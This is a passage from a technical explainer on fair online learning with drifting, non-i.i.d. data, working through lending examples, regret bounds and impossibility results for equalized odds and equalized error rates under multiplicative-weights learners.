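# Fair online learning when data are not i.i.d.: which guarantees survive a drifting population

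## Online learning, fairness measures and data that are not i.i.d.

Fair online learning is the study of algorithms that make decisions about people one at a time, update as outcomes arrive, and must treat groups equally by some stated measure. Banks, hospitals, employers and advertising platforms all face versions of this problem. Many of the fairness guarantees assume that people are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each person is a separate draw from one fixed population.

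Data about people arriving over time are often neither independent nor identically distributed. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) uses loans as one example. The share of borrowers who repay changes with the economy, so the draws are not identically distributed. A loan granted today can also affect whether the borrower, or the people around them, can repay a later one, so the draws are not independent. Whether a fairness guarantee still holds depends on the fairness measure, what the algorithm observes, and how badly the i.i.d. assumption fails.

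### A lender, round by round

Take a lender that decides on applicants one by one. The algorithm that makes the decisions is the learner. It has a set of d fixed predictors, known as experts, and combines their advice. One expert might be an old scorecard, another a model trained on recent loans, another the rule "reject everyone". Each of the T rounds runs as follows in the protocol of Blum and colleagues:

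1. An applicant from group $g(t)$ arrives.
2. The learner commits to a probability $p_f^t$ for each expert $f$, and follows that expert's advice with that probability.
3. The outcome $y(t)$ arrives: the applicant repays or defaults.
4. The learner sees the loss $\ell_f^t$ of every expert (say 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one) and suffers the expected loss $\sum_f p_f^t \ell_f^t$.

The classical way to set the probabilities is the multiplicative weights algorithm. Every expert starts with weight 1, and after each round the learner shrinks the weights of the experts that were wrong:

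$$w_f^{t+1} = w_f^t\,(1-\eta)^{\ell_f^t}, \qquad p_f^t = \frac{w_f^t}{\sum_j w_j^t}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the weights shrink. If $\eta = 0.1$ and one of two experts has made ten more mistakes than the other, its weight is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ times the better expert's. The learner still follows the worse expert about 26% of the time.

Following the expert with the best record so far is optimal on i.i.d. data, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), but like every other rule without randomness, it fails on a hostile sequence. Suppose a lender's two experts are "accept everyone" and "reject everyone". Someone who knows the lender's deterministic rule can send a defaulter whenever the lender is about to accept and a good borrower whenever it is about to reject, so the lender is wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two experts is wrong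 in each round, so the better one is wrong in at most half of them.

The difference between those two totals is the static regret: the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_f p_f^t \ell_f^t - \min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_f^t .$$

Multiplicative weights keeps regret small on any sequence. One version, Hedge, sets each expert's weight to $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the expert's total loss so far. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives an expected regret for Hedge of at most $\sqrt{2T \ln d}$ over $T$ rounds with $d$ experts. With 16 experts, that is at most about 235 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions and about 2,355 in a million. This regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average per round goes to zero.

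Low static regret is still a weaker promise than it sounds. Suppose one expert is always right before a recession and always wrong after it, the other is the reverse, and the recession comes halfway. Both are wrong half the time overall, so a learner that is wrong half the time has no static regret at all. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments*, make this complaint about earlier fair online learners. Dynamic regret is the stricter standard. It compares the learner's decisions $w_t$ with a sequence of comparators $u_t$ that may change from round to round, where $f_t$ is the loss function of round t:

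$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, f_t(w_t) - f_t(u_t) \,\bigr].$$

Dynamic regret reduces to static regret when the comparator never moves, as *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) points out. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret against a comparator that moves arbitrarily, so the bounds depend on the path length $P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|$, the total distance the comparator moves. According to *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026), the best possible rate is of order $G\sqrt{D(D+P_T)T}$, where $D$ is the diameter of the decision space and $G$ bounds the steepness of the losses. If the comparator moves a fixed amount every round, this rate is linear in $T$ and does not guarantee that average regret vanishes. If it moves only $\sqrt{T}$ in total, the regret grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the average still vanishes.

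### Measures of fairness

Suppose the lender has handled 100 applicants from each of two groups, and we know everyone's true outcome, including whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 8 |
| Would default, rejected | 45 | 72 |

The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay (the positive cases) whom the lender rejects. It is 10 out of 50 in group A and 4 out of 20 in group B, or 20% in both. The false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, is 10% in both. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so it holds here.

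Equalized error rates require the average loss per person to be the same in both groups, whatever kind of error causes it. The lender does not meet this requirement, because it makes 15 errors in group A and 12 in group B. It misses demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, by much more, approving 45% of group A and 24% of group B. These results are consistent with each other, because fewer people in group B would repay and that affects each measure differently.

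Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities, rather than yes-or-no decisions, to match observed frequencies within every group in a given collection. Of the 69 approved applicants in the table, 56 repay, so a lender that gave each of them an 81% chance of repaying would be right about approved applicants overall. It would be wrong about both groups, because 89% of those in group A repay and 67% of those in group B do.

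Fairness measures for online learning also differ in when they are applied. Blum and colleagues compare the groups over the whole history, so later rounds can offset early unfairness. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) requires fairness in every round. Others track the cumulative constraint violation, which is the sum over rounds of the amount by which a constraint was exceeded. If the tolerated gap in approval rates is 5 percentage points, a round with a gap of 8 points adds 3 to the total. Zhao and colleagues aim for this total to grow sublinearly with the number of rounds.

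An expert is fair in isolation if its own performance is equal across groups on the sequence. A learner that combines such experts is fair in composition if its expected performance is also equal across groups, up to a stated gap $\alpha$. Some learners are group-unaware, meaning they do not use group membership. For equalized odds, a mixture of fair experts can be unfair, because the mixture changes over time and the two groups' good borrowers may arrive at different times.

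### What the lender gets to see

Step 4 of the protocol gave the learner full-information feedback, meaning that after each round it sees how every possible choice would have done. A real lender gets less feedback, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) notes the same pattern in hiring and college admissions. Under this one-sided feedback, the learner sees how every expert would have done on an applicant only if it approves that applicant, and it never finds out whether a rejection was a mistake, as *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) explains. Under bandit feedback, the learner always sees the result of the choice it made but never the results of the others, like a doctor who can give a patient only one of several treatments.

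Under one-sided feedback, the lender sees only part of the table above. It knows that it rejected 55 people in group A, but not which 10 were good borrowers and which 45 were bad, or even how many there were of each. It can still check demographic parity, but it cannot check equalized odds or equalized error rates without approving some people it would rather reject. Bechavod and colleagues warn that a lender that enforces fairness only on the data it has gathered can end up badly unfair to the population it draws from.

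### Why i.i.d. data make the problem easy

If applicants are i.i.d., feedback is full, and every expert is fair in isolation, the lender can watch for n rounds, pick the expert with the fewest mistakes, and follow it from then on.

How long must it watch? Say the best expert's true error rate is lower than any other's by at least $\Delta$. The lender picks correctly if every observed error rate lies within $\Delta/2$ of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, limits the chance of a miss to $2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$ for each expert, hence to $2d\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$ for all of them together. To push that below $\delta$ the lender needs

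$$n = \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

rounds. The number of experts enters only through its logarithm. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and a 1% chance of failure, a thousand experts take about 2,440 rounds and a million experts about 3,820. After that the lender is as fair as the expert it follows, and whatever inequality crept in earlier is a shrinking share of the whole. Blum and colleagues call the task trivial in this case, and chose fair experts partly for that reason: any difficulty that remains must come from the order of the data.

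When nobody has vetted the experts, the i.i.d. assumption also makes past fairness a guide to future fairness. In the simplest method that Bechavod and colleagues describe, the lender starts by approving everybody. This is expensive, but it reveals every outcome and equalizes the false positive rates at 100%. The lender then works out how each candidate rule would have treated those first applicants, and uses only the rules that would have treated them fairly. Later applicants come from the same distribution, so a rule that was fair to the first batch is nearly fair to the rest, with a sampling error of about one over the square root of the batch size. An opening phase of about $T^{2\alpha}$ rounds, with $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2, therefore brings fairness to within about $T^{-\alpha}$ of the target, with regret of order $T^{2\alpha}$. For 10,000 applicants and $\alpha = 1/4$, ignoring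 constants, fairness is within 0.1 of the target and regret is 100.

Drift, a change over time in the distribution of people, outcomes or rewards, makes this inference invalid. The first batch then comes from a population that has since changed, and making the batch larger does not help.

### From mild drift to an adaptive adversary

The mildest departure from i.i.d. data is a change in outcome rates within groups and in nothing else. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this case. The share of good borrowers in a group moves, but good borrowers go on looking like good borrowers on paper, and bad ones like bad ones. A downturn that hits one group harder might work this way. For a fixed decision rule equalized odds then survive exactly, because both error rates look only at people with a given outcome. Approval rates do not survive.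 If $\pi$ is the share of a group that would repay, its approval rate is

$$\pi \times \text{(approval rate of good borrowers)} + (1-\pi) \times \text{(approval rate of bad borrowers)}.$$

Suppose that a year before the table, half of group B would have repaid, as in group A. The same rule would have approved 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% of group B, and demographic parity would have held. Parity then failed even though the rule stayed the same. Asiaee and Aryan prove that such a failure is unavoidable for any informative rule unless the changes in the two groups are in one exact ratio. The favorable result for equalized odds applies to fixed rules and does not carry over to a learner that keeps changing its mixture of experts.

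Assuming slow drift with a known bound lets any part of the environment change, including the recorded characteristics of good borrowers, but limits the total change. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) writes this limit as $\sum_{t=2}^{T} \|v_t - v_{t-1}\|_\infty \le V$, where $v_t$ describes the environment in round $t$ and the learner knows $V$ beforehand. The assumption suits rising wages or an ageing customer base better than a pandemic, since almost no lender could have specified $V$ in 2019.

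More demanding models include an adversary, a source of data that may choose the worst case. Proofs in these models do not depend on why the data change. In one such model, applicants' groups are drawn from a fixed distribution, while the adversary chooses who repays. This describes a lender's branch with a steady mix of customers in an unpredictable economy.

An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but not its random choices, and fixes the whole sequence of people and outcomes in advance. It models events that the lender's decisions don't affect, such as a national recession as seen by one small bank. An adaptive adversary chooses each example after seeing what has happened so far. It models people whose behavior or circumstances depend on earlier decisions, such as spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter, applicants who learn what raises their score, and borrowers whose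 earlier loans changed what they can afford.

This ordering is useful because a guarantee against an adaptive adversary also holds in the milder cases, and an impossibility proved under mild conditions also holds under severe ones. It is imperfect, because an adversary who controls only the outcomes can be either oblivious or adaptive.

### Proofs, experiments and records

A worst-case impossibility proof shows that every algorithm in some class fails on at least one sequence, but not how often such sequences occur in practice. An algorithm's guarantee covers every sequence that meets its assumptions, and no longer holds if, say, the true drift exceeds $V$. In experiments, one bad sequence is enough to rule out an algorithm for adversarial data, but no number of good runs can establish a worst-case guarantee. Lacking suitable drifting datasets, *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and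 Hammer, 2025) made its streams by shuffling two static income datasets ten times each, which leaves no systematic drift to test a learner against. A long-run record, such as ten years of hospital data, does contain real drift, but it is a single history and can show only how a method performs under the changes that occurred there.

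## Proofs about equalized odds

A fixed decision rule that satisfies equalized odds continues to satisfy it exactly under one common kind of drift. But a learner that switches between such rules under the same kind of drift can reject good borrowers from one group far more often than good borrowers from the other.

### A fixed rule when outcome rates change

Asiaee and Aryan proved the result for fixed rules. They assume that the share of good borrowers in a group can change, but that the distribution of application data among good borrowers, and among bad borrowers, does not. The result holds even if the groups have different cutoffs or more applicants start to come from one group.

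Suppose a rule approves 80% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones in both groups, and one group's base rate, the share who would repay, rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For that group:

| | Base rate 0.3 | Base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Approval rate | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Error rate | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. With base rate $\pi$, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR, it equals

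$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

which is 0.24/0.31 before the change and 0.40/0.45 after it. If the other group stays at a base rate of 0.3, the same rule now has a gap of 14 percentage points in approval rates, about 11 in precision and 2 in error rates. The gap in equalized odds is still zero.

The result depends on why the base rate moved. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants, half of them good borrowers, and a recession costs 100 of the good borrowers their jobs, so they would now default. If their applications don't show the job loss, the rule still approves 80 of them. The group now has 600 people who would default, and the rule approves 130 of them (the original 50 plus the 80). Its false positive rate rises from 10% to nearly 22%. If the recession spared the other group, equalized odds no longer holds. A lender couldn't detect this from the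 base rate alone, because the same fall from 0.5 to 0.4 could have been harmless. Asiaee and Aryan say their assumption is most plausible when baseline risk or exposure changes, and less so when the relation between people's features and their outcomes changes.

### Why switching between fair rules can be unfair

Blum and colleagues consider a learner that combines two experts. One rejects everyone. The other, which can stand for a scorecard, makes a mistake with probability $\beta = 1/4 + \sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is small, regardless of the applicant's group or outcome. Both experts satisfy equalized odds in every round. Rejecting everyone gives a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in each group, while the scorecard's two error rates are both about 25% in each group.

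Applicants come from group A or group B with equal probability throughout, and the learner is group-unaware. The adversary controls only who repays:

1. In phase one, the first T/2 rounds, everyone in group B would default. Half of group A would repay.
2. In phase two, the remaining T/2 rounds, everyone in group B would repay. Group A is as before.

In phase one the reject-everyone expert is wrong only about A's good borrowers, who are a quarter of all applicants. The scorecard is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time. The difference is tiny, but the learner can't ignore it, because the adversary could instead choose a phase two in which everybody defaults. The reject-everyone expert would then make no mistakes in phase two, so a learner that had relied on the scorecard in phase one could never make up for its extra mistakes.

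The proof makes this precise using approximate regret, which compares the learner's loss with $(1+\epsilon)$ times an expert's loss. If the probabilities the learner places on the scorecard in phase one sum to more than $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T$, its approximate regret against the reject-everyone expert exceeds $\tfrac{7}{8}\epsilon T$, which grows linearly. A low-regret learner therefore spends almost all of phase one rejecting everyone, and the alternative phase two never happens. The adversary can be oblivious because it knows the algorithm and can calculate in advance how much the learner will use the scorecard.

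In the phase two that actually occurs, rejecting everyone is wrong three quarters of the time and the scorecard is wrong about one quarter of the time. Over the whole sequence, the scorecard makes about T/4 mistakes. The learner has already made T/8, and following the scorecard for the rest would add another T/8, which already brings it to the scorecard's total. It must therefore switch to the scorecard quickly, and the probabilities it places on rejecting everyone in phase two can add up to at most $16\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T$.

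With T = 8,000, and $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore, the good borrowers fare as follows.

| | A: good borrowers | A: rejected | B: good borrowers | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase two | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,250 (62.5%) | 2,000 | 500 (25%) |

The gap is 37.5 percentage points, or 3/8. The false positive rates also differ, at 12.5% in group A and 0% in group B, because the learner approves bad borrowers only in phase two, when group B has none. By Theorem 1, for any $\alpha$ below 3/8, no group-unaware learner with vanishing approximate regret can be $\alpha$-fair in composition with respect to false negative rates. This holds even for balanced sequences like this one, where each group is half the population and half of each group would repay.

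Neither expert's odds change at any point. The only thing that drifts is group B's base rate, from 0 to 1, and that is exactly the drift that leaves a fixed rule's odds alone. A lender that used the scorecard throughout would reject 25% of good borrowers in each group. The switch is what makes the learner unfair, because it happens when half of A's good borrowers have already applied and none of B's have:

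$$\text{gap} = \Bigl(\underbrace{\tfrac12}_{\text{A's share before the switch}} - \underbrace{0}_{\text{B's share}}\Bigr) \times \Bigl(\underbrace{1}_{\text{miss rate before}} - \underbrace{\tfrac14}_{\text{after}}\Bigr) = \tfrac38 .$$

The same formula gives a smaller gap when the groups' good borrowers arrive at more similar times. If half of A's and 40% of B's arrived before the same switch, the gap would be 7.5 points.

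The figure of 3/8 is also a limit for long sequences, and a real algorithm switches less sharply. For multiplicative weights with a scorecard that errs 30% of the time and a learning rate of $\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$, a calculation from the expected losses gives a gap of about 20 points at T = 8,000 and about 30 points at T = 800,000. In the shorter sequence, the learner is still hedging for much of phase one, which happens to help group A.

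There is good reason to measure fairness over the whole history, even though the learner treats the groups equally in each round. In any given round, it rejects good borrowers from A and B with the same probability and doesn't use group membership, so it would meet a round-by-round requirement like the one Bechavod and colleagues use for i.i.d. data. The gap appears only when the rounds are added up. It matters because A's good borrowers did badly in phase one because of who else was applying. In both phases, the scorecard makes half as many mistakes on A's applicants as rejecting everyone does. B's 2,000 defaulters made rejecting everyone the better policy overall, which hurt A's 1,000 good borrowers.

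### When the learner sees group membership

A learner that sees each borrower's group can easily equalize the false negative rates on this sequence. It can use the scorecard on group A throughout, and on group B it can reject everyone in phase one and use the scorecard in phase two. It then rejects 25% of good borrowers in each group and makes fewer mistakes than either expert.

Running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group, the obvious way to use group membership, doesn't find this solution. A's copy soon settles on the scorecard. B's copy processes 2,000 defaulters in phase one, which gives the reject-everyone expert a lead of 500 mistakes. In phase two the scorecard reduces that lead by 0.75 mistakes per applicant, so the copy rejects roughly the first 667 of B's good borrowers and then a quarter of the other 1,333. That is about 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%, against 25%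 in group A, so the gap is now 25 points in the other direction.

Theorem 2 of Blum and colleagues shows that no way of using group membership works on every sequence. The theorem assumes an adaptive adversary, which sees the learner's current probabilities before choosing an outcome. Group A is now a minority, with a share b < 0.49 of applicants, and the two experts are "reject everyone" and "approve everyone".

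Phase one takes up 1/101 of the rounds, and everyone in group B would default. When an applicant from group A arrives, the adversary makes them a good borrower if the learner's probability of rejecting them is at least about 99%, and a defaulter otherwise. Group A's false negative rate is therefore about 99%, because its good borrowers appear only when the learner is almost certain to reject them.

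The learner cannot avoid the trap by always giving group A slightly more than a 1% chance of approval, because its regret would be too high. Suppose b = 0.2 and T = 10,201,000, so that phase one has about 20,200 applicants from group A. If the learner raises the chance of approval to 99% for fewer than 200 of them, the adversary makes everyone default for the rest of the sequence. The reject-everyone expert then makes fewer than 200 mistakes, all on A's few good borrowers, while the learner makes more than 200 by approving slightly over 1% of at least 20,000 defaulters. The proof sets the 99% threshold so that this excess is a fixed fraction of the expert's loss, and approximate regret grows linearly with T. A low-regret learner therefore has to raise the chance to 99% often enough to meet at least 200 good borrowers from group A, in expectation.

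In phase two, everyone in group B would repay and everyone in group A would default. Approving everyone is now right about 80% of applicants, so a low-regret learner can't go on rejecting most of group B. The proof bounds B's false negative rate by about $0.5/(1-b)$, and the gap is then at least

$$0.99 - \frac{0.5}{1-b} = \frac{0.49 - 0.99b}{1-b}.$$

At b = 0.2, B's rate is at most 62.5% and the gap is at least 0.365. The true gap on this sequence is larger, because the proof replaces b with its upper limit of 0.49 in the mistake count for the approve-everyone expert. Keeping b lowers the bound on B's rate to $(b + 0.01)/(1-b)$, or about 26%, and raises the lower bound on the gap to about 0.73.

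The imbalance between the groups matters because the learner could always restore equality by rejecting B's good borrowers too, which causes far too many mistakes when B is 80% of applicants. When the groups are the same size, approving everyone and rejecting everyone are each wrong about half the applicants in phase two. A learner could then reject all the good borrowers in both groups without doing worse than the approve-everyone expert. Blum and colleagues say that their impossibility result cannot extend to the fully balanced case, where the groups are equal in size and half of group A would repay. They leave open which group sizes and base rates would allow a learner to be fair in composition.

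No later paper appears to have settled this. The closest general theory is in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021). Approachability is the study of when a player can steer its average result into a target set, whatever its opponent does. If the set is convex, the player can do this if and only if it has a good enough reply to every fixed strategy of the opponent. The paper applies this test to calibration, demographic parity and equal average payoffs, but not to equalized odds.

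A learner choosing between fair experts can reply well to every fixed distribution by following the best expert. Equalized odds still don't fit, because the set of fair histories isn't convex. Two fair histories can combine into an unfair one. Suppose a lender rejects all good borrowers one year, 10 from group A and 40 from group B, and approves all of them the next year, 40 from A and 10 from B. Within each year, good borrowers in both groups are rejected at the same rate. Over the two years, however, the lender has rejected 20% of A's good borrowers and 80% of B's. This can happen because the false negative rate divides by the number of good borrowers in each group, which the adversary controls here.

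### What the proofs assume, and what a designer could give up

Both theorems depend mainly on requiring low regret on every possible sequence, including the ones that never occur. On the sequence of Theorem 1, a lender that always followed the scorecard would satisfy equalized odds and make about 2,000 mistakes in 8,000 decisions, the same number as the low-regret learner. It would have high regret only if the alternative phase two arrived, where it would make 2,000 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for rejecting everyone. A designer who accepts that risk can have equalized odds on any sequence by picking one fair expert and never switching.

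The theorems also concern expected rates over long sequences, and they require the number of good borrowers in each group to grow in proportion to T. This excludes trivial cases where a group has three good borrowers and one unlucky rejection produces a large gap. For Theorem 2, though, the construction guarantees only about one good borrower per 10,000 members of group A, so among 10,000 applicants with b = 0.2 the expected number could be as low as 0.2. Even in the example with 10.2 million applicants, the general regret bound of $\sqrt{2T \ln d}$ allows about 3,760 extra mistakes, far more than are at stake in phase one, so that bound alone wouldn't force a learner into the trap until T was much larger.

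The adversary in Theorem 2 is also hard to find in real life. Whether people repay can depend on how a lender treats them, but it hardly depends on whether the lender's probability of rejecting them was 98% or 99%. Theorem 1 requires only that one group's base rate change halfway through, so it is the more worrying result for a lender that is not allowed to use group membership. Neither theorem covers a learner that sees groups and faces an oblivious adversary, which is probably the case that matters most in practice.

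In both proofs, the learner sees how every expert did in every round. A learner with one-sided or bandit feedback has strictly less information, so it would do no better.

Another option is to ask for a different kind of fairness. Blum and colleagues show that separate copies of multiplicative weights do preserve equalized error rates. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, drop equality between groups and ask that the learner do nearly as well on each group as the best available rule for that group. They argue that when everyone wants an accurate decision, as with a medical treatment, it would be absurd to make one group's predictions worse for the sake of balance. In Theorem 2, for example, the only way to equalize the rates is to reject B's good borrowers as well.

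Blum and Lykouris's guarantee holds for adversarial data and overlapping groups, but only if performance is measured by the number of mistakes. For performance measured by the unweighted average of a group's false positive and false negative rates, they give an example in which no single rule can do nearly as well on two overlapping groups as each group's own best rule. This happens even when all the data are available in advance, so drift is not the cause.

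A designer could also try to control an error rate directly instead of competing with the best expert. Online conformal prediction does something similar for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of possible outcomes, by adjusting their size so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, contain the true outcome. According to *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), such guarantees are possible on arbitrary sequences, and also within groups. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, give a version for multiple groups that needs no learning rate. These guarantees don't give equalized odds as they stand, because they are measured over everyone in a group, while the false negative rate is measured only over people whose outcome turns out to be positive.

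### What changes when the data are i.i.d.

If the distribution is fixed, a learner can bound its regret and its violation of equalized odds together. Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) do this with an algorithm called G-FORCE in *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*. They attribute the earlier impossibility to an adaptive adversary who chooses which person arrives, but the impossibility in Theorem 1 requires only an oblivious adversary, with groups arriving at random.

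G-FORCE runs four copies of multiplicative weights, one for each combination of group and outcome. When an applicant from group A arrives, the lender knows the group but not the outcome, so the algorithm picks at random between the copy for A's good borrowers and the copy for A's bad borrowers. The chosen copy selects an expert, and the lender follows that expert's advice. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm updates only the copy for that group and outcome.

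Picking the wrong copy usually means more mistakes, and Sun and colleagues call the extra expected loss the cross-instance cost. With d experts and learning rate $\eta$, they bound the learner's total expected loss by

$$(1+\eta)\,L_{f^*} + \frac{4\ln d}{\eta} + C,$$

where $L_{f^*}$ is the loss of the best expert and C is the cross-instance cost summed over all rounds. C can grow linearly. If it averages 0.05 per round, it adds 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, so the bound doesn't guarantee vanishing regret.

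For fairness, suppose each expert's own gap is at most $\kappa$. The bound on the gap in false positive rates is

$$\bigl|\mathrm{FPR}_A - \mathrm{FPR}_B\bigr| \le \bigl|\,(1+\eta-\gamma(\eta))\,\mathrm{FPR}_{f^*} + \kappa(1+\eta) + Q\,\bigr|, \qquad \gamma(\eta) = \frac{\ln(1-\eta)}{\ln(1-\eta(1+\eta))}.$$

Here $\mathrm{FPR}_{f^*}$ is the false positive rate of the expert that does best on bad borrowers, and Q depends on how often the algorithm picks each copy. A bound of the same form holds for false negative rates. To make both Q terms zero, the algorithm solves a set of linear equations for its picking probabilities. If the equations have no exact solution, it takes the closest fit.

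A learning rate of 0.05 limits the gap to about 2 percentage points if every expert is perfectly fair, Q is zero, and the best expert's false positive rate is 20%. With the learning rate of 0.35 that Sun and colleagues use in their experiments, the limit is 13.5 points.

Their experiments compare G-FORCE with one copy of multiplicative weights per group. In a synthetic test, group A made up 90% of the population, and the base rates were 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Each of four experts was perfect on one combination of group and outcome and guessed at random on the rest. G-FORCE reduced the gaps in both error rates from about 49 points to between 18 and 20. When B's base rate was 0.6, the simpler method did slightly better. The theoretical guarantee is very weak in this test, because each expert has a gap of 50 points in one of its error rates and the bound is above 67 points.

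On the Adult income dataset, G-FORCE reduced the gap in false negative rates from 17 points to 8 and the gap in false positive rates from 5 to 4, while regret rose from 0.00 to 0.01. The improvements on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and on German Credit were smaller than or similar to the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues shuffled the order of arrival in every run, so none of these tests involves drift. They motivate the algorithm partly by pointing to populations that shift as people react to decisions, but their fairness bound assumes constant group shares and base rates.

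Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) present a newer method for i.i.d. data in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. They score each classifier by its accuracy, minus a penalty for its fairness gap, minus the cost of using it. Their learner uses Thompson sampling, so in each round it draws a score for every classifier from its current posterior distribution and uses the classifier with the highest draw. For immediate feedback and a fixed population, they prove that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with a larger constant when one group is small. Their main example is demographic parity. For equalized odds, the learner would keep separate estimates for each group and outcome and wait for the outcome before updating them.

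Their fairness regret adds up the gaps of the classifiers the learner chose. This is reasonable on i.i.d. data, because the learner comes to rely on the best-scoring classifiers and people experience those classifiers' gaps. But on the sequence of Theorem 1, both experts have an equalized-odds gap of zero, so the fairness regret would be zero in every round even though the lender rejected 62.5% of one group's good borrowers and 25% of the other's.

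## Proofs about equal error rates and regret within groups

Equalized error rates can hold under any order of arrival if the experts themselves satisfy them. Blum and colleagues prove this for a method that runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group, the same method that failed on equalized odds.

### One copy of multiplicative weights per group

When an applicant from group A arrives, the lender follows A's copy, and only A's copy learns from the outcome. The adversary may choose both the outcomes and the order in which the groups arrive. The order does not affect the proof, because each copy processes only its own group's applicants.

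Let $L^*_g$ be the total loss of the best expert on group g, and $\hat L_g$ the learner's expected loss on the same people. For a fixed learning rate $\eta$ below 1/2, Blum and colleagues show that

$$(1-4\eta)\,L^*_g \;\le\; \hat L_g \;\le\; (1+\eta)\,L^*_g + \frac{\ln d}{\eta}.$$

Both bounds on the learner's loss come from the total weight of all d experts. Each round multiplies this total by about one minus the product of $\eta$ and the learner's expected loss, so the final total shows how much the learner has lost. That total is at least the best expert's weight, so the learner can't have lost much more than that expert. It is also at most d times the best expert's weight, because no expert has a larger one, so the learner can't have lost much less.

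A regret bound normally limits only how much worse the learner does than the best expert, but equal error rates across groups also require a limit on how much better it does. Suppose the best expert errs on 20% of each group. Without a lower bound on its error, a learner could err on 5% of group A and 20% of group B and have no regret in either.

Each expert has the same error rate in both groups, so the same expert is best in both. Call its error rate e. If each group has at least n members, the two inequalities give

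$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 5\eta e + \frac{\ln d}{\eta n}.$$

Blum and colleagues allow for e as high as 1. To keep the gap below $\alpha$, they set $\eta$ to at most $\alpha/6$ and require $n = 6\ln(d)/(\eta\alpha)$, which makes the first term at most $5\alpha/6$ and the second $\alpha/6$. With 10 experts, a permitted gap of 0.05 and $\eta = 0.05/6$, $n$ is about 33,000 people per group. If the smaller group is a tenth of applicants, the lender needs about 330,000 decisions. Halving the permitted gap quadruples these numbers, while going from 10 experts to 1,000 only triples them.

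The requirement is conservative for a good expert. If e is 20% and the learning rate is 0.025, the same formula gives a lower requirement of about 3,700 people per group.

The 8,000-applicant sequence that defeated group-unaware learners on equalized odds is a useful check. Separate copies treated the two groups' good borrowers unequally there, but their error rates were equal all the same:

| | Group A | Group B |
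|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers rejected | 500 of 2,000 | about 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Defaulters approved | 500 of 2,000 | almost none of 2,000 |
| All errors | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | about 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) |

The theorem's assumption that the experts are fair is a strong one, though, because drift can make an expert unfair even if the expert doesn't change. In the earlier example of a fixed scorecard, a rise in one group's base rate from 0.3 to 0.5 opened a gap of 2 points in error rates. With "reject everyone" the gap would have been 20 points. If the experts' own gaps are at most $\kappa$, the bound on the learner's gap rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\kappa$. The increase is tolerable for the scorecard, where $\kappa$ is 0.02, but with "reject everyone" in the pool $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the guarantee is of little use.

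### One shared learner

If the lender runs a single copy for everybody and ignores group membership, the guarantee no longer holds. Theorem 4 of Blum and colleagues uses two experts and four phases of equal length, with 1,000 people per phase in the version below. The last column is calculated for multiplicative weights with a learning rate of about 0.013.

| Phase | Who arrives | Expert who is right | Expert 1's lead afterwards | Learner's expected errors |
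|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A | Expert 1 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 2 | Group B | Expert 2 | 0 | 948 |
| 3 | Group A | Expert 2 | −1,000 | 53 |
| 4 | Group B | Expert 1 | 0 | 948 |

Each expert errs on exactly half of each group. In phase 1, the learner quickly settles on expert 1, which does well on group A. Then group B arrives and expert 1 is wrong about everyone in it, but it has a lead of 1,000, so the learner keeps following it until the lead is nearly gone, at the end of the phase. With the experts level again, group A returns and the learner quickly settles on expert 2, which starts to fail when group B returns.

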